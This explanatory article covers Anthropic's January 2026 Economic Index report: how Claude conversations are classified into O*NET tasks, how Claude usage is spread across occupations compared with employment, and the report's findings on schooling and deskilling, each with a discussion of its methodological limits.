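# How Claude usage is spread across occupations: the Anthropic Economic Index report of January 2026

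## How does Anthropic work out which jobs Claude is used for?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public datasets on what people and businesses do with Claude, the American company Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic (2025) launched the Index on 10 February 2025 to study AI's effects on labor markets and the economy over time. Anthropic (2026) published the fourth report, *Economic primitives*, on 15 January 2026. It covers two million records from one week of November 2025. Anthropic found that usage clusters in a small number of tasks, above all programming, and that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to need more schooling than the average task in the US economy. Both findings depend on a series of classifications that link private conversations to occupations, and Claude makes nearly all of them.

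The method comes from the paper behind the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which matched a million conversations from December 2024 to a government list of work tasks. A second release followed on 27 March 2025, according to Anthropic's public data repository, *EconomicIndex* (2025). *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), dated 15 September, added breakdowns by country and US state and the first records from business customers. The January 2026 report added five measures, the "economic primitives" of its title, which describe how hard a task was, what it was for and how well it went. Its conversations ran mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a short summary by Anthropic, so its figures predate Claude Opus 4.5 and every later model.

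Anthropic has published two more editions since the January report. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), released on 24 March 2026, uses data from February. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a survey of users. In mid-November, Anthropic's Index page still listed 26 June 2026 as its last update.

### The government's list of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a set of tasks, because a machine may take over one task and leave the rest to the worker. The Index follows this approach and takes its tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. O*NET holds nearly 20,000 task statements, ranging from narrow ones, such as "Print or request transportation carrier tickets" for travel agents, to ones broad enough to fit several occupations.

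The occupations belong to the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the federal system for sorting jobs. Its broadest level has 22 civilian major groups, including Computer and Mathematical, Educational Instruction and Library, and Transportation and Material Moving. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts American workers in the same groups, so Anthropic can compare a group's share of Claude usage with its share of employment.

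Handa and colleagues listed several limitations of using O*NET. The database is static, so it has no entries for work that AI creates. Many of its task statements are vague or nearly duplicate one another. It also describes American jobs, while Claude's users live all over the world.

### The two samples

Half of the January report's records come from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic took a random sample of one million conversations by users on the Free, Pro and Max plans between 13 and 20 November 2025. A conversation can have many turns, as the user corrects Claude or asks for more.

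The other million come from the same week of traffic on the API (application programming interface), which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. A company might use it to sort incoming emails or run a coding tool. API customers pay for the amount of text Claude processes, while Claude.ai subscribers pay a flat fee. The sample covers only "first-party" traffic, meaning requests that go directly to Anthropic. Anthropic calls the Claude.ai sample consumer data and the API sample enterprise data, but notes that these labels are only mostly accurate. Many people, for example, use Claude.ai for their jobs.

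### From a conversation to an occupation

Anthropic's researchers use Clio, an in-house tool in which Claude answers set questions about each sampled conversation. The researchers receive only totals and do not read the conversations. Handa and colleagues described how Clio matches conversations to occupations.

Anthropic first screens conversations by having Claude answer yes or no to whether each one possibly involves an occupational task. Because "possibly" is a low standard, many conversations about personal matters also pass.

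Claude then picks a task. The full list was too long for the model to process at once, so the researchers first arranged it as a tree. Software grouped the task statements by similarity of meaning, in neighborhoods of about 40, and Claude proposed broader headings, removed duplicates and placed each task under the heading that fitted it best. The tree has 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 O*NET tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude chooses a top heading, then one of the headings beneath it, and continues down until it reaches a single task. Claude is instructed to choose the task the assistant performed or, if several fit, the most pertinent one. If a user has Claude repair a spreadsheet formula and then draft a cover letter in the same conversation, only one of those tasks is counted. When the researchers let Claude choose up to three tasks per conversation,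 the results were qualitatively similar.

Clio next drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, which protects privacy and removes some statistical noise. People may therefore use Claude for tasks that don't appear in the data. In a sample of a million conversations, 15 is 0.0015% of the total, and more rare tasks would meet the minimum in a larger sample. A little over 3,000 tasks met both minimums on Claude.ai in November 2025. For some analyses Anthropic set a higher minimum, such as 100 conversations per task when it correlated the new measures across tasks.

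The last step is to split each task's conversations equally among the occupations that O*NET lists it under. If 9,000 conversations match a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 3,000, even if one has a hundred times as many workers as another. An occupation's usage is the sum of these amounts over all its tasks, and a major group's usage is the sum over its occupations.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 of Claude's classifications by hand and judged 95.3% acceptable at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of the O*NET task. With only 150 cases, the last figure has a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way from chance alone. The cases came from conversations on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets staff read those, and they may differ from ordinary conversations.

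A second check gave a similar result. The researchers had Clio sort 2.8 million conversations into clusters of similar requests, matched whole clusters to tasks, and compared the resulting usage shares with those from matching each conversation separately. For broad occupational groups, the two sets of shares correlated at 0.95 or better. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Much of the decline comes from near-duplicate tasks in O*NET. For example, one task covers troubleshooting network problems and another covers initial debugging, and a conversation could be matched to either. The cluster run also covered different weeks and skipped the occupational screen, which would have lowered the agreement somewhat. Even so, a percentage for a major group is more reliable than a percentage for one task. These tests used the Claude models of late 2024.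 The January 2026 report used Sonnet 4.5 as its classifier, and Handa and colleagues expected accuracy to improve as models did.

### Tasks, not workers

Suppose a student pastes a failing program from a class assignment into Claude.ai and asks what is wrong with it. People debug software for a living, so the conversation passes the screen. Claude then follows the computing branch of the tree to a task such as modifying existing software to correct errors. O*NET assigns that task to programming occupations, so the conversation is counted as programmers' work in the Computer and Mathematical group, even though no programmer was involved.

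The same thing happens throughout the data. Handa and colleagues gave the example of questions about diet, which fall under dietitians' tasks whether they come from dietitians or from people planning their own meals. Similarly, someone who asks for a basic omelette recipe is not necessarily a cook. Anthropic estimates that only 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were for work, while 19% were for coursework and 35% for personal purposes.

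The Index classifies tasks, not users' jobs. Even if a third of conversations involve computer and mathematical tasks, programmers may not make up a third of users or account for a third of usage.

A survey that Anthropic reported in June 2026 gives some idea of how far people's jobs can differ from the tasks they use Claude for. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for things other than managing. The comparison is rough because the respondents chose to answer and used Claude fairly often, but a gap that large is hard to explain by sampling. For computing, both figures happened to be roughly 30%. Anthropic also acknowledged in that report, when discussing work done at night and on weekends, that it "can't conclusively identify the jobs" of the people making the requests.

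### What counts as one use

Each Claude.ai conversation counts once, regardless of length, so heavy users can be counted many times. This could inflate the share of programming, since programmers often open a new chat for each bug. Handa and colleagues tested this by counting accounts instead of conversations, and the occupational pattern barely changed.

In the API sample, each record is instead one prompt and one response. Anthropic has no metadata linking a request to earlier ones, and some records come from the middle of a longer session. If a coding tool calls Claude forty times to finish one repair, that repair has forty chances of landing in the sample, while a job that needs one call has one chance. Percentages of API traffic are therefore shares of calls, not jobs. Software work probably takes more calls per job than sorting emails does. If so, programming's share of API records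 is larger than its share of the jobs that businesses complete with Claude. An account-level check like the one Handa and colleagues ran would not correct for this, because the repetition happens within a single job.

### The five primitives

A task label such as "debugging" may mean correcting one line or reworking an entire codebase, and the two have very different consequences for the demand for programmers. For the January report, Anthropic therefore had Claude answer nine further questions about each record and grouped the questions under five headings.

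*Complexity* covers the time a competent professional would need without AI, the time the work takes with AI, and whether the user brought several tasks to one conversation. *Skills* covers whether the user could have done the task alone and how many years of education a reader would need to understand the prompt and the response. The report also uses a separate estimate of the schooling an O*NET task requires, which doesn't depend on how the prompt is written. *Purpose* is work, coursework or personal use. The student's debugging session counts as coursework here but as a programmer's task in the occupational count. *Autonomy* is how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Success* is Claude's own judgment of whether it completed the task.

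Anthropic illustrated the measures with two groups of Claude.ai requests:

| Measure | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a professional without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Time with AI | about 15 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Education needed to read prompt and response | about 13.8 years | 9.1 to 9.4 years |
| User could have done it alone | 82% | 96% |
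| For work | 64% | 17% |
| Autonomy (1 to 5) | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Success | 61% | 78% |

Besides the primitives, the report keeps an older measure, the split between automation and augmentation. Claude sorts each record into one of five modes or answers that none fits. Two modes count as automation. In *directive* use, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and in a *feedback loop*, the user mainly reports results, such as a new error message, while Claude does the work. The other three modes count as augmentation. In *task iteration*, the user and Claude refine something together; in *learning*, the user wants an explanation; and in *validation*, the user asks Claude to check work already done.

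A task can be fully automated but involve little autonomy. When a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, the user does none of the translating, but Claude has few decisions to make.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and found that 90.7% had the best label for their mode. They also noted that people may rework Claude's answer after leaving the chat, so some apparent automation may really be augmentation. Changes over time need particular care because Anthropic has changed the classifier between reports. When Appel and colleagues ran the same August 2025 conversations through two versions of Claude, the automation share was 45% with the older model and 49% with the newer. That difference is as large as the reported fall in automation on Claude.ai between August and November, when Anthropic switched classifiers again, though Anthropic describes such effects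 as modest.

### Why only "directional accuracy"

Anthropic had little to test the new measures against. For Claude.ai, it compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. The team revised the questions that did badly and discarded some. Claude's answers matched human ratings of success better when the question was simple than when it was elaborate. Having Claude reason in writing before it answered helped substantially only with the two time estimates and with autonomy, so the team kept that step for those three. The chapter on the measures gives no agreement rate to compare with the 86% for tasks or the 90.7% for modes.

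Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for the nine answers. Tasks with higher scores should really be longer, harder or more successful than tasks with lower scores, but the numbers themselves may be off. For instance, Claude may underestimate the years of education that many tasks need. Two outside comparisons support this limited claim. Claude's time estimates correlate with the time that software engineering tasks actually took, and occupations whose tasks attract prompts at a higher reading level have a larger share of workers with a bachelor's degree. Neither comparison tests the success scores. Claude grades its own work from the transcript, so it cannot know whether the user ran the code or sent the letter.

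Directional accuracy is enough to rank kinds of work if Claude makes similar errors on all of them. If it underestimated every prompt's reading level by a year, the ranking would not change. Errors that vary with the kind of task could change it. When a program fails, it usually produces an error message that the user pastes back into the chat, but the chat may contain no sign that advice about a family quarrel was bad. This difference could explain some of the gap between 61% and 78% in the table.

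## How unevenly was Claude used across tasks and occupations?

In one week of November 2025, people used Claude.ai for a little over 3,000 different O*NET tasks, roughly 15% of the government's list. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations and 32% of API records. Modifying software to correct errors was the most common task in both samples, accounting for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about a tenth of API records.

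The ten most common tasks made up more than 23% of Claude.ai conversations. If people had used it equally for 3,000 tasks, any ten would have made up about 0.33%. In a sample of one million conversations, about 60,000 were for correcting software errors, while tasks outside the top ten averaged at most about 250 each. Anthropic says usage follows a power law, in which a few items have very large counts and many have small ones.

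The top-ten share depends partly on how O*NET words its tasks. Near-duplicate entries split debugging among several tasks, which lowers the share. Broad entries raise it because conversations that belong elsewhere are matched to them. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), a study of how well chat data represent the American workforce, cites evidence of the second effect from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and Tyler Schumacher. When those economists surveyed workers, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in chat data. In one set of ChatGPT conversations, more than 15% were matched to a single task, editing written materials or documents, although only 1.6% of workers have jobs that include it. Claude's matching may have the same weakness, though it matters less for whole occupational groups.

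### Shares by occupational group

Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records. No other group came close in either sample.

On Claude.ai, educational instruction and library tasks came second with 15%. Most of this was helping with coursework and review and preparing teaching materials. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media had 11%, and Anthropic attributes the group's recent growth mainly to copyediting and writing and refining fiction. Office and administrative support had 8%. Claude.ai also had more conversations than the API in groups such as community and social service and healthcare practitioners, because people ask it for personal advice.

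Businesses used the API differently, with office and administrative tasks making up 13% of records, arts and media 6%, and education only 4%. Anthropic takes the office share as a sign that companies are automating routine work such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling. This work is spread across many kinds of request. When Anthropic grouped API records by request instead of by O*NET task, writing personalized sales emails to other businesses made up 0.47% of records, analyzing emails and drafting replies 0.28%, and building and maintaining invoice systems 0.24%.

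These percentages come from two chapters of the January report that disagree slightly. In the first chapter, computing makes up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of API records, and in the second it makes up 36% and 52%. Education on Claude.ai is 15% in one chapter and 16% in the other, and office work in the API is 13% in one and 15% in the other. Anthropic gives no reason for the differences.

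The figures probably differ because the two chapters divide by different totals. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), published with the January data, defines a group's share as a percentage of classified O*NET tasks only. It defines a single task's share as a percentage of all usage, including conversations that matched no task and those that the privacy filter removed. Leaving out the unclassified records would raise every group's share by the same proportion, and the published numbers fit this. On Claude.ai, the first chapter's figure is about 94% of the second's for both computing and education. In the API, it is 88% for computing and 87% for office work. If this explanation is right, about 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 12% of API records had no classified task. Yin and Ogut also list computing at 36% of Claude.ai conversations for November.

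### Comparison with employment

A group's share of usage means little without knowing how many people do that kind of work. Yin and Ogut therefore divide each occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment:

over-representation ratio = share of Claude usage ÷ share of employment

A ratio of 1 means that an occupation's tasks are as common in Claude usage as its workers are in the labor force. The current employment shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs, and their tasks make up 34% of Claude.ai usage, so their ratio there is 10. Their tasks make up 46% of API usage, which gives a ratio of about 14.

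In the table below, the shares for the groups that barely appear are from February 2026, the month for which Yin and Ogut list all 22 groups. The other rows show shares for November 2025, taken from the first chapter of Anthropic's report where it gives them and from the second chapter otherwise.

| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude.ai | Share of API | Ratio, Claude.ai | Ratio, API |
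|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 34% | 46% | 10 | 14 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.3% | 11% | 6% | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Educational instruction and library | 5.9% | 15% | 4% | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.4% | 8% | 13% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Food preparation and serving (February) | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Building and grounds cleaning (February) | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
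| Construction and extraction (February) | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Transportation and material moving (February) | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last four groups employ about a quarter of American workers, but their tasks made up only 1.3% of Claude.ai conversations in February. Adding production, repair and healthcare support brings the totals to 39% of jobs and 3% of conversations.

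Arts and media work is nearly as over-represented on Claude.ai as computing, even though its share of usage is 11% and computing's is 34%. Small groups can also have a high ratio of usage share to job share with very little usage. Farming, fishing and forestry had only 0.5% of Claude.ai conversations in February, but it has 0.3% of jobs, so its ratio was about 1.7.

Several white-collar groups had ratios below 1. In February, the ratio on Claude.ai was about 0.7 for business and financial tasks, 0.6 for management and 0.5 for healthcare practitioners. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which matched a different collection of chats to O*NET, identifies legal services as the white-collar field with the least use. Legal tasks were also rare on Claude.ai, at 0.6% of conversations, but legal occupations have only 0.8% of jobs, so their ratio of about 0.75 was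 higher than management's.

An occupation group can have a ratio below 1 even if people often use Claude for its work, because usage shares must add up to 100% and computing's large share pushes the others down. The 66% of Claude.ai conversations outside computing correspond to 96.6% of jobs, an average ratio of about 0.7. Office and administrative support is therefore typical of non-computing work, while transportation, at 0.02, is far below even this average.

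Yin and Ogut interpret the ratio as a measure of which workers a platform reaches. The data don't fully support this, because the Index counts tasks, not workers. Restaurant workers probably account for even less usage than the 0.7% for food preparation, and education's ratio of 2.5 is weak evidence of how much teachers use Claude. The ratio also compares worldwide usage with American employment. These problems could change a ratio of 2.5 considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between computing and transportation, whose ratios differ by a factor of several hundred.

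### Work, study and personal use

Claude.ai's mix of work (46%), personal use (35%) and coursework (19%) contrasts with the API, where Anthropic classified 74% of records as work.

Coursework's share (19%) is larger than the education group's (15%), even though that group also includes teachers' lesson preparation. Some coursework must therefore fall under other groups, such as computing.

Computing probably makes up a larger share of work conversations than of all conversations on Claude.ai. Work accounts for 64% of software development requests. If the same were true of the whole computer and mathematical group, which makes up 34% of conversations, work-related computing would be about 22% of all conversations and 47% of those for work. The 47% is close to computing's 46% share of the API. This calculation is rough, because software development requests and the occupational group do not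 cover exactly the same conversations, but it suggests that much of the variety on Claude.ai comes from students and people using it in their private lives.

### Augmentation and automation

On Claude.ai, 52% of conversations were augmentation, 45% were automation, and 3% were neither. In the API, about three-quarters of records were automation.

Nearly all of the difference comes from directive use, which Anthropic put at 32% of Claude.ai conversations and 64% of API records. Subtracting these from the automation totals leaves roughly 13% and 11% for feedback loops, the other automated mode.

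Part of the API's high figure comes from how Anthropic collects the data. Each API record contains only one prompt and one response, so it cannot show a user revising a draft with Claude over several turns. A programmer who works closely with Claude for an hour may produce dozens of records that each look like a simple instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that this explains some of the difference between the samples, but it also expects businesses to choose tasks that suit automation.

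Augmentation led automation by seven points on Claude.ai in November, but that lead could depend on the choice of classifier. When Appel and colleagues tested a different classifier, the automation share moved by four points. If the augmentation share moved as far in the opposite direction, the gap would change by eight points, enough to reverse the lead. It is safer to say that Claude.ai users divide about evenly between the two kinds of use.

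### Many occupations, few conversations

Although Claude usage is concentrated in programming, Anthropic also found that it now extends to many occupations. In the data for its first report, 36% of jobs had usage for at least a quarter of their tasks. By January 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 49%, based on the combined data from all its reports.

"Jobs" here means occupations, each counted once however many people work in it. An occupation's task coverage is the share of its O*NET tasks that appear in the data. A task appears if it has at least 15 conversations, the minimum set for privacy, so a task with 15 conversations adds as much to coverage as correcting software errors, which has 60,000.

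An occupation with 20 tasks has a quarter of them covered once five have 15 conversations each. That is 75 conversations in a sample of a million, or less than 0.01%. All 3,000 tasks could meet the 15-conversation minimum with 45,000 conversations, or 4.5% of the sample, so usage could be far more concentrated than it is and they would all still appear in the data. A task that O*NET lists under several occupations can also add to the coverage of each, whereas the usage shares divide its conversations among them.

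Coverage therefore measures how widely people have tried Claude, while usage shares measure where most of the activity is. Even by coverage, use was shallow in most occupations. Anthropic found in earlier work that only about 4% of jobs had usage for three-quarters of their tasks.

The rise from 36% to 49% probably overstates how much usage spread. The first figure comes from one round of data and the second from several rounds pooled, and pooling can only add tasks. Suppose people bring a certain task to Claude at a constant rate of about 12 times per million conversations. By chance, the task would reach 15 conversations in about 23% of million-conversation samples. Over four samples, it would do so at least once about 64% of the time. Its occupation's coverage would therefore tend to rise as the reports accumulated.

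Sample size matters for the same reason. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* repeats the coverage calculation with a different minimum because its dataset has fewer conversations than Anthropic's. Some of the increase in Anthropic's figures may well be real, since people found new uses for Claude during 2025 and the models improved. Separating that from the effect of pooling would require comparing the first sample with the November sample alone, using the same minimum and the same number of conversations, but Anthropic gives only the pooled figure.

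## How much education does this work require?

Anthropic's other main finding in January was that people bring Claude tasks that need more schooling than the average task in the US economy. "High-education work" can mean that the task needs a lot of schooling, that only an educated reader could follow the user's prompt, or that the user is educated. These often differ. For example, a teenager might ask what a court ruling means, which is the kind of task a lawyer does, in words simple enough for a child to read.

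Anthropic estimated the schooling that tasks require and the reading level of prompts, but not users' own education. Anthropic surveyed users for the June 2026 edition and reported their occupations and years of experience, but not their degrees. The Index therefore gives only indirect evidence about how educated Claude's users are.

### Predicting the schooling of a task

O*NET does not list the education each task requires, so Anthropic estimated it from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' education figures for whole occupations. An existing language model turned each task statement into an embedding, a list of numbers in which statements with similar meanings get similar values. Anthropic then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts years of schooling as a weighted sum of those numbers:

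predicted schooling = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the numbers in the embedding and the b's are the weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (occupation's schooling − predicted schooling)² + λ × (b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²)

The first part grows when predictions are wrong. The second grows when weights are large, which makes the model less likely to fit quirks in the wording of individual tasks. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

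All of an occupation's tasks have the same number of years of education in the training data, but the model's predictions for them differ. Legal secretaries, for example, are assigned 12 years, equivalent to a high school education. One of their tasks is searching legal publications and databases for laws and rulings relevant to a pending case. The model predicts 17.7 years for this task because it resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

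By this measure, the average task in the US economy needs 13.2 years of schooling. The average task in Claude usage needs 14.4, about the level of an associate's degree, which normally takes two years of college.

In the chart that accompanies these averages, Anthropic weights tasks by employment, not by how often people bring them to Claude, so programming's large share of usage does not explain the gap. The 14.4 years describe the range of tasks that people have tried with Claude, and the task in an average conversation may require more or less schooling.

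Anthropic had no measurements of the schooling that individual tasks require, so it could not directly check predictions such as the 17.7 years. The model has learned which tasks resemble the work of educated people. Some employers ask for degrees that the work doesn't need, and the predictions reflect those requirements too.

### The reading level of prompts

The average prompt reading level on Claude.ai was 12.2 years in November 2025, about the level of a high school graduate. The average was 13.8 years for software requests and about 9 for everyday personal ones.

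The June edition gives averages by what Claude produced. Prompts that led to an academic paper averaged more than 16 years of education, roughly a bachelor's degree, and 15% of those conversations were at doctoral level. Prompts for recipes and personal guidance averaged less than 10 years.

The measure depends on how people write as well as on what they want. A prompt like "why does this crash" will score low even if an experienced engineer typed it. If a student pastes in a journal article and asks for a summary, the prompt may score high because it includes the article. Anthropic uses this measure, rather than predicted task schooling, to compare time savings across education levels.

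Anthropic checked the reading levels against workers' degrees. For each occupation, it compared the average reading level of prompts matched to the occupation's tasks with the share of workers aged 25 and over who had at least a bachelor's degree, using Census Bureau survey data from 2022 and 2023. The two rose together. But the chart plots averages for 20 groups of occupations, so it doesn't show how far individual occupations depart from the trend. The degree data also describe the people who hold these jobs, who may not be the people who wrote the prompts.

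By February 2026 the average had fallen to 11.9 years. Over the same three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter holidays in some countries and partly to an influx of casual users. If coursework prompts take about four more years of education to understand than personal ones, a shift of seven percentage points would lower the average by 0.28 years, which is nearly the whole decline.

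### What the tasks pay

Anthropic also assigns each task the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it. On Claude.ai the average was $49.3 in November and $47.9 in February, a fall of about 3%. Both are above the US average wage. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, such as those about sports results or the weather, and to coding work moving to the API, where the average task wage has risen.

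This average weights tasks by how many conversations involve them, so programming raises it. A student's debugging counts at a programmer's wage, so the average does not measure what users earn.

### Students in the education group

The occupational group that includes teachers and professors accounts for 15% of Claude.ai conversations. Much of this is students' coursework, so the share does not necessarily mean heavy use by highly educated professionals.

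When Claude helps a student with a chemistry problem, the conversation counts as a teacher's task. The predicted level of schooling therefore reflects teachers' degrees, even if the student is still in high school.

What Claude produces does not cleanly separate students from teachers either. In the June data, 11% of coursework conversations produced educational materials, which sound like something a teacher would make. Another 21% produced documents and reports, and 20% produced explanations. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* cites earlier findings that students use Claude to create reports and analyze lab results, while educators use it to build lesson materials.

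Students' coursework can also raise the 14.4-year average. Once enough of their questions match a teaching task, that task counts as covered by Claude and is weighted by the employment of the teachers who do it.

### Removing Claude's tasks from jobs

Anthropic used predicted task schooling to work out what would be left of each job if workers stopped doing the tasks that appear in Claude usage:

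change in schooling = average for the remaining tasks − average for all tasks

A negative number means the remaining work needs less schooling, which Anthropic calls deskilling. Most occupations had negative numbers, but some had positive ones. The table shows some of the tasks behind three results, with predicted years of schooling where Anthropic gives them.

| Occupation | Tasks removed | Tasks remaining | Result |
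|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analyzing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7); reviewing published materials and recommending changes (16.4) | Drawing sketches to illustrate materials (13.6); observing production and development work (13.5) | Less schooling |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5); computing travel costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) | Less schooling |
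| Property managers | Maintaining sales records (12.8); reviewing rents against market rates (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architecture firms; meeting with boards | More schooling |

If technical writers had only the four tasks listed, the average schooling their work requires would fall from about 15.6 years to 13.6. For travel agents, the average would fall from 12.6 years to about 11.8. It would also fall for several teaching occupations, because Claude covers grading, advising students, writing grants and doing research, but not lecturing in person or managing a classroom.

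The effect on the whole economy would be smaller than these examples suggest. Claude's tasks are about 15% of the O*NET list. If they also made up 15% of the employment-weighted total, removing them would lower the average education required from 13.2 years to about 13.0. If they made up 30%, the average would fall to about 12.7.

The exercise also counts a task as removed from the job if it appears in the data at all, even if people rarely bring it to Claude. In about half of Claude.ai conversations, the user works with Claude and still does part of the task. Claude also judged only 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, and Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks. A technical writer who has to check Claude's analysis of a field still needs to know the field. Anthropic acknowledges that AI might therefore make professionals' expertise more valuable instead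 of displacing them.

AI can also make a task easier without removing it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimated the two effects separately. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rate the expertise needed for 19,265 O*NET tasks, first for a person working alone and then for one with an AI assistant, and converted the ratings into months of training. They counted a task as removed if the model judged that AI could do at least 80% of it, and 21% of tasks met that threshold.

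The share of tasks at the second-highest of five levels of expertise, which corresponds to about a year of training, was 30% without AI and 8.4% with an assistant. Occupations' requirements fell more because tasks became easier than because tasks disappeared. If that is right, Anthropic's exercise leaves out the larger effect and probably understates deskilling. Even property managers might have an easier job if AI helps them prepare loan applications and negotiations.

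These ratings are a language model's judgments about a hypothetical situation. Hosseini and Lichtinger advise caution with them, but found some support in Anthropic's usage data. People more often handed over tasks that the model had rated as automatable, and more often asked for explanations on tasks it had rated as easier with AI. The balance between the two effects depends on how capable the AI is, since a stronger model could fully automate more tasks.

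### Expertise and schooling

Anthropic based the exercise on research by two MIT economists, Autor and Thompson (2025). In *Expertise*, they argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which of its tasks machines take over. In their model, workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise. Each occupation consists of several tasks, and its workers must be able to do all those that machines have not taken over.

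When machines take over an occupation's expert tasks, more people qualify for the remaining work, so employment rises and competition from the newcomers lowers wages. When machines take over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment falls.

A later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), illustrates this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work was automated by computers. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, and accounting clerks kept the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Between 1980 and 2018, their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. Scanners and management systems took over tracking and price calculations from inventory clerks, who were left with counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%.

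Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations over this period. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction from wages.

Anthropic applied the theory to its own examples, assuming that schooling can stand in for expertise. On that assumption, "deskilling" would lower wages and raise employment for technical writers and travel agents, while property managers would see higher wages and less employment.

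Schooling is an imperfect substitute for expertise, however. Autor and Thompson measure expertise by the vocabulary of a task description, counting a task as expert if its description uses uncommon words that belong to a particular field. These can be terms from plumbing or masonry as well as engineering. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure pay 16% to 31% more, even after the economists account for education. Anthropic gives the example of electricians connecting wires to circuit breakers and transformers, a task that gets a low score for schooling but would count as highly expert.

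This difference can reverse the prediction. Suppose AI takes over an electrician's written reports and cost estimates. If these tasks are predicted to need more schooling than wiring, Anthropic's method would show deskilling and suggest lower wages. But the electrician may have lost the simpler part of the job by Autor and Thompson's measure, in which case wages should rise. Anthropic's method is probably more reliable for office jobs, where the tasks that need more schooling are more often the expert ones.

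The same task can also require expertise in one job and be routine in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a central skill for an editorial assistant. Average schooling also obscures the hardest remaining task, which determines who can enter an occupation if everyone in it must be able to do all the remaining tasks. Technical writing could lose several demanding tasks and still be closed to newcomers because one remains. Autor and Thompson's own data work also relies on averages, so it has the same problem as Anthropic's.

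### Would deskilled jobs grow?

The employment prediction is less certain than the wage prediction. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink, because there is less work for people to do. If travel agents no longer planned trips, their job would be easier to enter, which would raise employment, but the reduced amount of work would lower it. Anthropic based its prediction only on the job being easier to enter.

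The outcome also depends on how much more of a service customers buy when it gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand responds strongly. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that if AI halves both the time needed for a piece of research and its price, the world needs more researchers only if demand more than doubles. Economists know little about which occupations would meet that condition. Anthropic also cites Webb (2020), who found that both employment and wages fell in occupations whose tasks new patents could automate.

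Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the theory on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled part of the job, as with a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialized part, as with junior software engineers.

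The wage result supports Autor and Thompson, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the increase as slight over two and a half years. Hosseini and Lichtinger summarize the same study more cautiously, saying that advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise requirement but not where automation lowered it. Job postings measure hiring rather than employment, so the 6.1% decline does not directly test whether easier jobs attract more workers.

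The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the consultancy PwC, uses Klein Teeselink and Carey's approach to classify jobs worldwide. It estimates that AI lowers the expertise needed in about half of advertised jobs and raises it in about a quarter. Like Anthropic, PwC finds deskilling more common than upskilling. The agreement is more useful because PwC measures expertise rather than schooling, but both estimates depend on judgments about which tasks AI can take over.

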